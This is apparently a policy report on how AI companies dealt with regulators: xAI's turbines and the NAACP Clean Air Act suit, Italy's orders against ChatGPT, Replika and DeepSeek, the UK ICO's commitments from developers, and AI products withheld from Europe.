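xAI has said that its temporary units comply with all applicable laws, in a statement that Power 107 quoted in *NAACP sues xAI over air pollution near Memphis data center*. Its consultant told the state in November 2025 that the smaller turbines were running with catalytic controls and the larger ones with water injection, a less effective way to reduce nitrogen oxides. By the NAACP's count, only the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines on site in spring 2026 had catalytic controls.

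Officials have mostly defended the project on economic grounds. Mississippi told the court that closing the plant would cause "immediate and substantial disruption" to the state's economy. In August 2025, the Memphis city council voted to set aside a quarter of the city's expected tax revenue from xAI for the neighbourhoods closest to the company's sites.

The federal government added a military argument in the Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). The motion included a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who called the continued operation of xAI's chatbot Grok a matter of "paramount national security". Stanley wrote that Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. Grok's military use is a reason to fear a sudden loss of power, but it does not explain why the turbines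 should lack the controls that xAI accepted in Memphis.

Southaven's residents had no chance to comment before the turbines arrived. The first public sign of the plant was its noise. Neighbours began to complain about it in November 2025, when 18 turbines were already powering the data centre. The nearest homes are half a mile from the site and an elementary school is about a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. One NAACP member, a nurse who lived less than a mile from the site, wore earplugs at night and later moved away. Residents have filed a proposed class action over the noise. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, Law360 reported in *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

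The health argument is mainly about the turbines' potential emissions. The NAACP says that even with 27 turbines, the plant could release about 1,730 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than twice as much as the next largest industrial source in the Memphis area. By November 2026, the alleged total had passed 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The area already had poor air, and the American Lung Association gave the counties on both sides of the border an F for ozone in 2026.

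There is less evidence of actual harm. The law center cites a study based on NASA data that found that nitrogen dioxide rose 3% after xAI arrived in Memphis. A regional change of that size could have several causes. If xAI had obtained permits first, there would be better data, because a major source has to monitor its effect on the air.

### The lawsuit and what it has settled

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce it. It asked for civil penalties and an order to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and proper controls. In May it sought a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continued, and the court scheduled a hearing for 24 August. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, still listed a shutdown among the plaintiffs' demands at the end of October.

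xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the turbines were exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue and that citizen suits of this kind are unconstitutional. In July it added that the plaintiffs were interfering with decisions that Congress had left to government bodies, according to MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

The Justice Department went further and claimed it could end the suit itself. The Clean Air Act lets the federal government join any citizen suit, and the department argued that this includes a right to dismiss one. It reasoned that because penalties go to the US Treasury, a plaintiff who seeks them is using the government's enforcement power and cannot do so against the government's wishes. If the court had agreed, citizen suits could have proceeded only with the government's consent, which would have made them of little use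 in cases like this one, where officials side with the company.

Judge Debra Brown rejected that claim on 19 October 2026. She let the government join the case but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she refused xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her holding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She also held that citizen plaintiffs sue over harm to themselves and so do not exercise the government's executive power.

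That ruling removes the exemption that the state's 2025 letter largely relied on, but it does not decide whether xAI is liable. The claims that xAI built and ran the Southaven plant illegally, failed to install required controls and exceeded emission limits remain allegations. The claim that it broke the law in Memphis is also an allegation, and no court is considering it.

Local regulators in Memphis and Southaven agreed with xAI and never refused it anything. The company is willing to fight a state when it disagrees, and has sued California over its training-data law. Mississippi's approval may not protect xAI, however. The NAACP argues that the Clean Air Act imposes strict liability, so good faith is no defence. Under Mississippi's own rules, a later permit does not excuse a company for building without one.

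### What xAI gained and what it paid

Shelby County took about six months to approve xAI's January 2025 permit application. At that pace, xAI could have had a permit by December 2024 if it had applied when the project became public. Instead, it began running turbines in the summer of 2024, roughly six months earlier than if it had applied promptly and waited for approval, and about a year before it received its permit.

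The Southaven permit took 201 days from application to approval. The first 18 turbines were all powering the data centre by early November 2025, four months before the permit was approved. xAI gained more than those four months, because a company that had waited for the permit would only have begun to build in March 2026.

The cost to xAI has so far been small. It had to remove turbines from Memphis and pay for lawyers, and Mississippi has declined to take enforcement action. If the NAACP wins, the court can impose up to $124,426 for each day of violation. Counting one violation a day from 1 August 2025 to 5 December 2026, the maximum would be about $61 million. If 27 turbines ran at full power, the daily maximum would add about one cent to the cost of each kilowatt-hour they generated. American industrial customers typically pay eight or nine cents per kilowatt-hour. The court could count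 several violations a day, but it could also set the penalty well below the maximum.

An order to shut down the turbines would cost xAI far more than the fine, because it could leave expensive chips idle. But running the turbines before getting permission made such an order harder to get. By the time the NAACP reached court, the Pentagon was using Grok and could argue that the power had to stay on. Having the federal government as a customer brought xAI closer to being what Pollman and Barry call "too big to ban".

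## Italy's orders against ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has ordered three chatbot companies to stop before it had finished investigating them. The orders went to Luka, the San Francisco company behind the companion chatbot Replika, in February 2023, to OpenAI that March, and to DeepSeek in January 2025. Because the same regulator used the same legal power each time, the companies' responses can be compared fairly directly. OpenAI negotiated a return to Italy within a month. Luka withdrew from the country and was fined after it returned. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it.

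### The power to halt a service

The GDPR lets a data protection authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently, without going to court first. The president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, can issue such an order alone if the matter is too urgent to wait for the full panel, which must then ratify it. The president issued one against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, and the panel ratified it on 8 April. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

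Such an order forbids the company to process the data of people in Italy. Since a chatbot can't reply without processing what the user types, the company must itself block users in Italy or break the law. The Garante's €20 million fine against Clearview in 2022 had little effect on the company, which had no Italian customers, but a chatbot company with many users in Italy risks losing them from the first day of an order.

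### OpenAI's four weeks out of Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed information about users' conversations and subscribers' payments. The Garante announced its order 11 days later, with immediate effect, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was training its models on their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists two further grounds for the order: ChatGPT gave false information about people, and the service did not check users' ages, although it was meant for those over 13.

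OpenAI geo-blocked Italy almost immediately. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company deferred to the Italian government but believed it was following all privacy laws. On 3 April OpenAI told the Garante by email that it was willing to meet, and two days later its top managers met the panel by video. In letters on 6 and 7 April it offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order.

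The Garante answered on 11 April with nine conditions, set out in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*. It would suspend the halt if OpenAI met seven of them by 30 April.

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline in 2023 | Notice or substance |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an explanation of how it trains on personal data, addressed to non-users as well | 30 April | Notice |
| Show users in Italy the privacy notice when they sign up or return | 30 April | Notice |
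| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Mostly notice |
| Let people object to its use of data about them that it got from third parties | 30 April | Substance |
| Let users object to training on their own chats | 30 April | Substance |
| Let people have false data about them corrected or, if that is technically impossible, erased | 30 April | Substance |
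| Ask users in Italy their age and turn away minors | 30 April | Substance, but easy to evade |
| Run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online | 15 May | Notice |
| Submit a plan for verifying ages, then carry it out | 31 May for the plan, 30 September to begin | Substance |

Under the GDPR, people can object to processing that a company justifies by its own "legitimate interest", but not to processing based on a contract. The Garante therefore gave the objection forms a legal footing when it ruled out a contract as the legal basis.

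ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after it had left. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and given people across the EU a form to refuse the use of their data in training. The Garante had required that form only for people in Italy. Three days earlier, OpenAI had given users everywhere a setting to keep their new chats out of training. These two changes reached far more people than the Garante could have protected by itself, probably because one version of the product is cheaper to run than a separate one for Italy.

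The Garante settled for measures that a software company could build in three weeks. None of its nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain a model, or to remove Italians' data unless somebody asked, and the models stayed as they were. The geo-block had not kept Italians' data out of ChatGPT's answers either, because a user in Paris could still ask about a person in Rome. Picking out Italians in its training text would have been at least as hard for OpenAI as picking out British faces would be for Clearview.

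OpenAI had reasons to settle quickly that had little to do with its Italian sales. Other European regulators were watching the case, and on 13 April they formed a joint task force on ChatGPT. If OpenAI had defied Italy, it might have faced similar orders in much larger markets. In the earlier calculation, that risk belongs under L, the losses other than the fine.

The Garante had less leverage once ChatGPT was available in Italy again. OpenAI had met the conditions for restoring the service, but the Garante later accused it of never carrying out a required information campaign, which was not due until 17 days after ChatGPT's return.

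### The fine and the court in Rome

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign about ChatGPT's use of data. It found that OpenAI had not run the 2023 campaign, had not reported the March leak to it, had not identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data, had explained too little to the public and had no system for checking ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which would put that revenue at roughly €750,000.

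OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision and released the guarantee.

The court decided the case on jurisdiction alone. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles data across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main European establishment. OpenAI told the court that it had created an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's first order. The Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened formal proceedings only 20 days before that recognition, and it reached its decision almost nine months after it.

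The Garante had sent Ireland its files on the violations it regarded as continuing, but argued that it could still punish those OpenAI had completed before the Irish recognition. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up in the EU before a final decision. She also noted that other national authorities had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

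The rule is sensible because it prevents two regulators from claiming the same case, or all of them from declining it. But it also lets a company change its regulator in the middle of a case by opening an office, even if its servers and customers stay where they are. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the ruling as an example of abuse, but the dates only partly support that reading. American technology companies have long chosen Ireland as their European base, and OpenAI had created its subsidiary before the Garante acted.

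Because the judge did not rule on OpenAI's other arguments, no court has decided whether the company broke the law in 2022 and 2023. The law firm ADVANT Nctm writes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the Garante's procedural defeat is in practice a defeat on the merits. The Garante has taken the decision off its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

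The 2023 halt therefore achieved more than the fine did. It brought changes within a month, whereas the fine took 19 months to impose and was overturned 16 months later. The Garante could still halt a service whose European base is in Dublin, because the court listed urgent provisional measures among the exceptions to the one-stop shop, though the GDPR limits such measures to three months.

### Replika

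On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before its ChatGPT order, the Garante used the same power against Replika, an app that offers users an artificial friend or romantic partner. It ordered Luka, the app's developer, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The app asked new users for little more than a name, an email address and a gender, and it could produce sexual replies to users who had said they were children. The Garante added that Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal basis, since children can't validly agree to one.

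Luka withdrew Replika from Italy. Within days it also stopped the chatbot's erotic conversations for users worldwide, which upset many who were paying for them. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said Replika had never been intended for such use, but in March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Italian order contributed to the decision to stop the conversations.

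In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka added an age gate and a fuller privacy notice, among other measures. Luka had waited more than four months after the halt for these terms, while OpenAI received its conditions in less than two weeks. Luka was far smaller than OpenAI, had less at stake in Europe, and did not send its top managers to meet the panel within a week, as OpenAI had.

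The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 and announced the decision in May. It found that in February 2023 the company had no proper legal basis, an inadequate privacy notice and no age checks. It also tested the age checks Luka had since added and found them deficient. It ordered Luka to correct the faults and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model. Of the three cases, Replika is the clearest example of a company making the required change in form but leaving much of the problem in place. It also shows the value of retesting a product instead of relying on the company's description of it.

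### DeepSeek's answer to Italy

DeepSeek's chatbot gained millions of downloads within days in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante gave the two Chinese companies that run it 20 days to say what personal data they collected, whether they used it for training and whether they stored it in China. They replied almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. Garante Privacy (2026) lists this decision first in its account of the year.

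DeepSeek's legal claim was weak. A foreign company falls under the GDPR if it offers people in the EU a service, even a free one, and Italians had been downloading the app from their local app stores.

DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order. But people who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website stayed open to anyone in Italy. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not block Italian visitors. It had no Italian office for the Garante to visit or bank account for it to freeze, and its chatbot was free, so it had no Italian income at risk.

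DeepSeek later cooperated with Italy's competition and consumer regulator, which is separate from the Garante. In June 2025 the regulator opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent facts. DeepSeek offered binding commitments to improve the warnings, and the regulator closed the case in January 2026 without finding a violation. The settlement is hard to reconcile with the claim that DeepSeek did not operate in Italy, since better warnings for Italian users make sense only if Italians are using the product. But it required little of DeepSeek, because a clearer warning is far easier to provide than an account of what happens to users' data in China.

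### DeepSeek's answer to South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began asking DeepSeek similar questions at the end of January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local representative on 10 February and admitted a few days later that it had given too little thought to Korean law. The commission advised DeepSeek to suspend the app while making corrections, and the company removed it from Korean app stores on 15 February. Existing users could still use the app, and the website remained available.

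The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud business owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. It also published a privacy policy in Korean and let users keep their prompts out of training. The commission recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts destroyed. The app returned to the stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after it had left.

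DeepSeek thus rejected the Italian regulator's authority but accepted the Korean commission's within two weeks. The Korean commission initially asked for less, since it did not restrict existing users and let DeepSeek carry out the suspension itself. DeepSeek had also had more time to find advisers, and during those weeks several governments banned its app from official devices. Either difference, or a greater interest in the Korean market, could explain the change of tone.

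Only part of the Korean outcome can be checked. Anyone can read the new privacy policy, and engineers can monitor where the app sends its data, but the commission largely has to trust that Volcano Engine destroyed the prompts it already held.

### Ten developers and the UK regulator

Britain's ICO has pursued much the same aims without halting any chatbot. In December 2024 Stephen Almond, an ICO director, wrote in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024) that the ICO had found a serious lack of transparency in the industry, especially about training data. In 2025 the ICO began supervising 11 developers. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO chose them based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data.

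On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of the eleven companies had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its talks with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into its chatbot Grok. The investigation covers the use of personal data and the creation of sexualised images.

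*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists what the ICO wants from developers that train on personal data. They must identify a lawful basis, explain what they do, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The Garante's April 2023 conditions already included most of these requirements. Italy obtained these measures from one company in four weeks by shutting the service, while the ICO took about two years to get commitments from ten companies.

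DeepSeek is the most surprising name on the list, because UK data protection law is nearly identical to the European law that the company had rejected in Italy. But the ICO was not threatening to shut down its service, and by 2026 DeepSeek had already settled with regulators in Seoul and Rome.

The published examples are modest, since both concern documentation. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain each purpose for which it uses personal data when developing a model. Apple said it would add details of its purposes, safety measures and filters to its privacy documents and to its legitimate interests assessment, which weighs a company's reasons for using data against people's rights. Some of the other commitments, such as better ways for people to exercise their rights, could be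 more substantial.

Outsiders can check the notices by comparing old and new versions. They generally can't see a legitimate interests assessment, which a company need not publish, or measure how well a filter removes personal data before training. The public depends on the ICO to check these, and the ICO says it is monitoring progress. The phrase "made, or committed to make" also covers both finished changes and promised ones. Some companies might have made the same changes anyway for other regulators, whereas OpenAI faced a deadline and a closed service in Italy, so it almost certainly acted because of the regulator's order.

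The ICO has previously obtained more than changes in wording. ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) reports that its talks with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta led to changes, including a stop to some data processing until the companies could meet their obligations. Such a pause has nearly the same effect as the Garante's halt, except that the company agrees to it. Data protection law has also delayed several launches across Europe.

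Neither the Garante nor the ICO has solved the underlying legal problem. The ICO concedes that current training practices make it technically hard to comply with data protection law, and it has raised this with the government. Ministers also want the ICO to help the industry, and in January 2026 they asked it for a plan to enable safe AI innovation, according to the ICO's response (2026). The hardest case is sensitive information, such as a person's health or religion, which developers can hardly avoid when they copy large parts of the web. Jameson notes in *Mind the gap* that none of the GDPR's permitted grounds for using such data fits model training neatly. A regulator that enforced this part of the law strictly might have to stop nearly every large model, which helps explain why both regulators have accepted better notices and opt-out forms instead.

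## AI models and features withheld from Europe

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy because a regulator had ordered it to stop. In most other cases where an AI product reached Europe late or not at all, its developer held it back before any authority had ruled on it. The evidence points to regulation as the usual cause, mainly the GDPR and, in Apple's case, a competition law. There is no strong evidence so far that the EU AI Act has kept out any model, though commentators have often blamed it.

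### Why the AI Act gets the blame

OpenAI's video generator Sora was at first unavailable in the UK, where the AI Act does not apply, as well as in the EU, and it reached both at the end of February 2025. In January, an article in Fortune (2025) had called Sora the "latest casualty" of European regulation, after delays to products from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple.

Press reports have also connected the Act to decisions that had little to do with it. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* discussed Meta's July 2024 decision alongside the Act's newly settled deadlines, but Axios' *Scoop* (2024), which broke the story, reported that Meta's dispute was about the GDPR. A few months later, journalists attributed the delay of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode to the Act's ban on AI that infers people's emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) pointed out that this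 ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions. OpenAI announced the feature for the whole EU on 22 October 2024, more than three months before the ban took effect.

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose AI models began a year later, and the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. Companies prepare for laws in advance, so the Act could still have delayed some models or features in 2024 or 2025. Testing that requires a record of what companies released, when and where.

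### GovAI's count of 375 releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

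These percentages amount to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. The researchers list 68 delays and non-releases in total, so they seem to count a release twice if it was delayed or withheld in both markets.

They then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each one. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, while allowing that it might not be the only cause. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially where it limits training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text models. The researchers attributed nine cases mainly to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, which leaves three in neither group.

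GovAI's researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any regulation other than data protection law, had caused a delay. Their finding is supported by the trend over time, as delays became rarer while the Act's deadlines approached. In the first five months of 2026, when the Act's duties for these models already applied, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that delays declined because the companies had built up their legal teams and had more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

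The gap between the EU and the UK is harder to interpret. Because the two have such similar data protection rules, the researchers attribute the gap to stricter enforcement and slower guidance by the EU's data protection authorities, rather than to the AI Act, even though the Act applies only in the EU. Meta gave Axios much the same explanation in 2024. This adds less support than it seems to, because the researchers had to rely on public sources, and public information about a launch decision comes largely from the company itself.

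Companies have reasons not to be fully candid about why they withhold a product. Blaming regulation sounds better than admitting that a product isn't ready, and it may persuade lawmakers to relax the rules. A company that wants good relations with a regulator has an incentive not to blame regulation, and may give no reason at all. The figure of 56 is therefore uncertain, and probably more likely to be too high than too low.

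The headline percentages also count obscure and leading models equally. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The EU had to wait for one once, when web access to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was delayed there.

The data stop in May 2026, which matters most for the AI Act because the AI Office gained the power to impose fines three months later. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could create barriers later. They also noted that some models had gone only to vetted organisations, known as trusted-access release, and that US national security concerns might now limit European access more than European regulation does.

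### Meta's pause on European posts

In 2024, Meta wanted to train its models on public posts and comments by adults on Facebook and Instagram, and regulators did not formally refuse. Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, about the plan in March. From 22 May it sent people in Europe more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to an objection form. Meta relied on its "legitimate interest" under the GDPR, so it did not ask for consent.

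Campaigners objected to nearly every part of the plan. In a complaint described in Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe*, they called the term "artificial intelligence technology" too vague, argued that the training was irreversible and asked for an urgent halt.

Meta paused the training on 14 June 2024, and accounts of why differ. Ireland's Data Protection Commission welcomed a "decision by Meta" in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). In an update to Fratta's *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024), Meta attributed the pause to a "request" from the Irish regulator on behalf of its European counterparts. Axios wrote that Meta was ordered to stop. In *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the commission wrote that it raised its concerns and Meta then told it about the pause, which fits a request better than an order.

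Meta did not receive a formal refusal from regulators, but it had good reason to fear one. European authorities had the same power that the Garante had used against OpenAI a year earlier, and campaigners were asking them to use it. By stopping voluntarily, Meta avoided an order that could have been harder to reverse.

Meta then also said it would not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being, which no one had asked it to do. Fratta's post said that without local data, Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". But Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025, about two months before it began training on European posts, so the missing data had not made a launch impossible. Meta may instead have been waiting for legal clarity.

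In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion answering questions from Ireland's Data Protection Commission about training and deploying AI models. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) claimed that this opinion "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". The Commission describes the opinion as setting out general criteria for regulators to apply, and it recommended further changes after reviewing Meta's revised plan.

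Meta gave people more notice and an easier-to-use objection form. It also updated its measures for removing identifying details, its filters on training data and model output, and its risk assessments. Meta planned to begin training on 27 May 2025, 347 days after the pause. The regulator asked Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards worked.

Most of these changes resemble the notices and opt-outs that the Garante obtained from OpenAI. Meta kept the central feature of its plan, which was to use people's public posts unless they objected. The Irish regulator won better terms and nearly a year's delay.

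### Who may build with Llama

In July 2024, a month after the pause, Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model or later ones in the EU. Multimodal models handle images, audio or video as well as text. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It still planned to release a text-only model in the EU and the multimodal one in the UK.

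No regulator had told Meta not to release the model. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that companies were responsible for making their services comply and were welcome to offer those that did, according to Engadget's *Meta will withhold multimodal AI models from the EU amid regulatory uncertainty*.

Developers download Llama and run it on their own computers, so Meta could not block access from Europe as OpenAI had from Italy, and it used the licence instead. Llama 3.2 came out in September 2024, and its licence, quoted in Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, gives no rights to the multimodal models to anyone domiciled in the EU or any company with its principal place of business there. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, also showed a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU.

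Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes large exceptions to the restriction. An American company may build a product with the multimodal models and sell it in the EU, and its developers in an EU office may work on it. A French company may not build the same product, though its staff may use the American one.

Meta's terms are a strange way to protect Europeans' data, because a model contains the same personal information no matter who builds a product with it. They make more sense as protection for Meta, which avoids licensing the models to EU businesses and leaves foreign companies responsible for the products they sell there. The terms also put most of the burden on European developers, who then have a reason to complain to their own governments. Meta may have chosen them as a precaution, to put pressure on those governments, or for both reasons.

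Meta's later conduct weakens the case that it imposed the restriction as a precaution. It released Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month it announced that it would resume training on European posts and said its approach was lawful. The Llama 4 terms contain the same restriction, and Meta's website still listed it in August 2026, although much of the uncertainty about the GDPR that could explain it had gone. Meta may still have been worried about images, or may have seen little to gain from changing the terms of an ageing model.

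### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple's dispute is about competition. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms to let rivals' products work with their systems on equal terms. Before Apple gives its own assistant, Siri, new abilities on the iPhone, it therefore has to consider what other companies' assistants can do there.

Apple first withheld its AI features from European iPhones in October 2024, when it launched them in the United States. The features arrived in Europe in April 2025 after months of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it would leave a rebuilt Siri out of that year's new iPhone and iPad software in the EU. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026) lists what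 Europeans would miss, including a Siri app for returning to old conversations, new writing tools and a Siri mode in the camera.

Apple had offered the Commission a design called Trusted System Agent, an intermediary that would let rival assistants use the same features as Siri. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that Apple wanted to protect privacy by limiting the data assistants could see. Apple also proposed to launch Siri AI immediately and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. The Next Web reports that the Commission rejected both proposals.

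Regnier gave a different account of the talks. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes him as saying that Apple was "simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" of the standard required. These statements don't show whether Apple's design was inadequate or the Commission asked for something unsafe. The objection to the phased launch is easier to understand, because the launch could have given Siri a head start of up to 18 months over its rivals, and the DMA exists to prevent that kind of advantage.

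Apple came closer to being refused by a regulator than Meta did with Llama. The Commission does not license new features, so it never banned Siri AI, but it rejected specific terms on which Apple had offered to launch. Apple could have launched anyway, but a delay in the EU cost little compared with the fine it would have risked, which could reach 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $40 billion based on its 2025 revenue.

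Apple's choice of which devices to exclude also supports its explanation. European users were to get Siri AI on Macs and on the Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems the Commission has not brought under the DMA. If Apple had been worried about the GDPR or the AI Act, it would have had just as much reason to withhold the feature on Macs. But Apple was also applying pressure. It named the DMA in the title of its announcement, and in 2025 it had asked the EU to repeal the law.

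### Claude 3 Opus on the web

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, in March 2024. European developers could immediately build it into their products through the programming interface, but people in the EU had to wait 71 days to use it on Anthropic's website. The site had been open to the public in the United States and the UK since July 2023, so the EU had waited about ten months for the service.

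The difference between the two routes suggests a data protection problem. A business that uses the programming interface usually deals with the users and takes the main responsibility for their data. Anthropic has that responsibility on its own website, and it could read the Garante's conditions for OpenAI before it opened the site in Europe.

No regulator is known to have objected to Claude, and the AI Act was not yet in force when Anthropic delayed the model's EU release. Anthropic probably feared trouble with regulators or wanted to finish its preparations first, although a young company might also have waited because it lacked staff or language support. It does not seem to have used the delay to campaign against European law, so an attempt to pressure lawmakers is the least likely explanation.

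### Withholding as a bargaining move

A company may geo-block a product out of legal caution, to put pressure on lawmakers, or both. Users see the same block in each case, so the company's other actions are better evidence of its motives. In September 2024, the month it released Llama 3.2 without European rights, Meta and other companies signed an open letter calling regulatory decisions "fragmented and unpredictable". GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* quotes an analyst, Nick Reiners, who thought the complaint had some basis. Reiners said the GDPR is unclear about copying data from the web, so national authorities had reached slightly different conclusions.

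In Hirschman's terms, Meta and Apple used a small exit (withholding a product) to strengthen their voice (their objections to the rules). Both stayed in the EU, which is too large a market to give up. Meta kept Facebook, Instagram and its text models there, and Apple kept selling iPhones. They gave up relatively little by holding back one feature, and European customers could see what they were missing. Withholding features can also provoke officials, as when the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, publicly attacked Apple's decision to hold back its first AI features.

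It is unclear how far such pressure has worked. Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that by mid-2026 the European Parliament was considering the Digital Omnibus, a package meant partly to make data rules easier for AI developers to follow. The article also quotes John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, who wants policymakers to treat delayed access as one factor when they design AI rules. His advice is reasonable, but if officials count every delay against regulation, companies have a stronger incentive to create delays and blame them on the rules.

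### Muse and Dots after August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose AI models in August 2026. Since then, no developer appears to have withheld a frontier model from the EU because of the Act. But two prominent AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks such as booking travel or sending emails through a user's accounts, arrived late.

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September, and *Meet Muse* (Meta, 2026) announced its arrival in the EU on 7 December. The UK had received it only two weeks earlier, according to *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Act does not apply in the UK, so it is unlikely to explain most of the EU's three-month wait. A version for Meta's AI glasses is due in the EU in the coming months.

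Privacy is a more plausible concern for a product that reads people's accounts. Hutchinson's *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (2026) notes continuing worries about Muse's access to user data. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) describes separate settings for what the agent may read and whether Meta may use conversations to improve its models. These settings address familiar data protection questions, but they don't prove that a regulator asked for them.

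OpenAI presented its agents, called Dots, on 29 September. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reported that individual Pro subscribers in the EU, the UK and Switzerland could not use them and that OpenAI gave them no release date, while Business Premium customers had access everywhere. OpenAI opened Dots to individual subscribers in all three on 2 December, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

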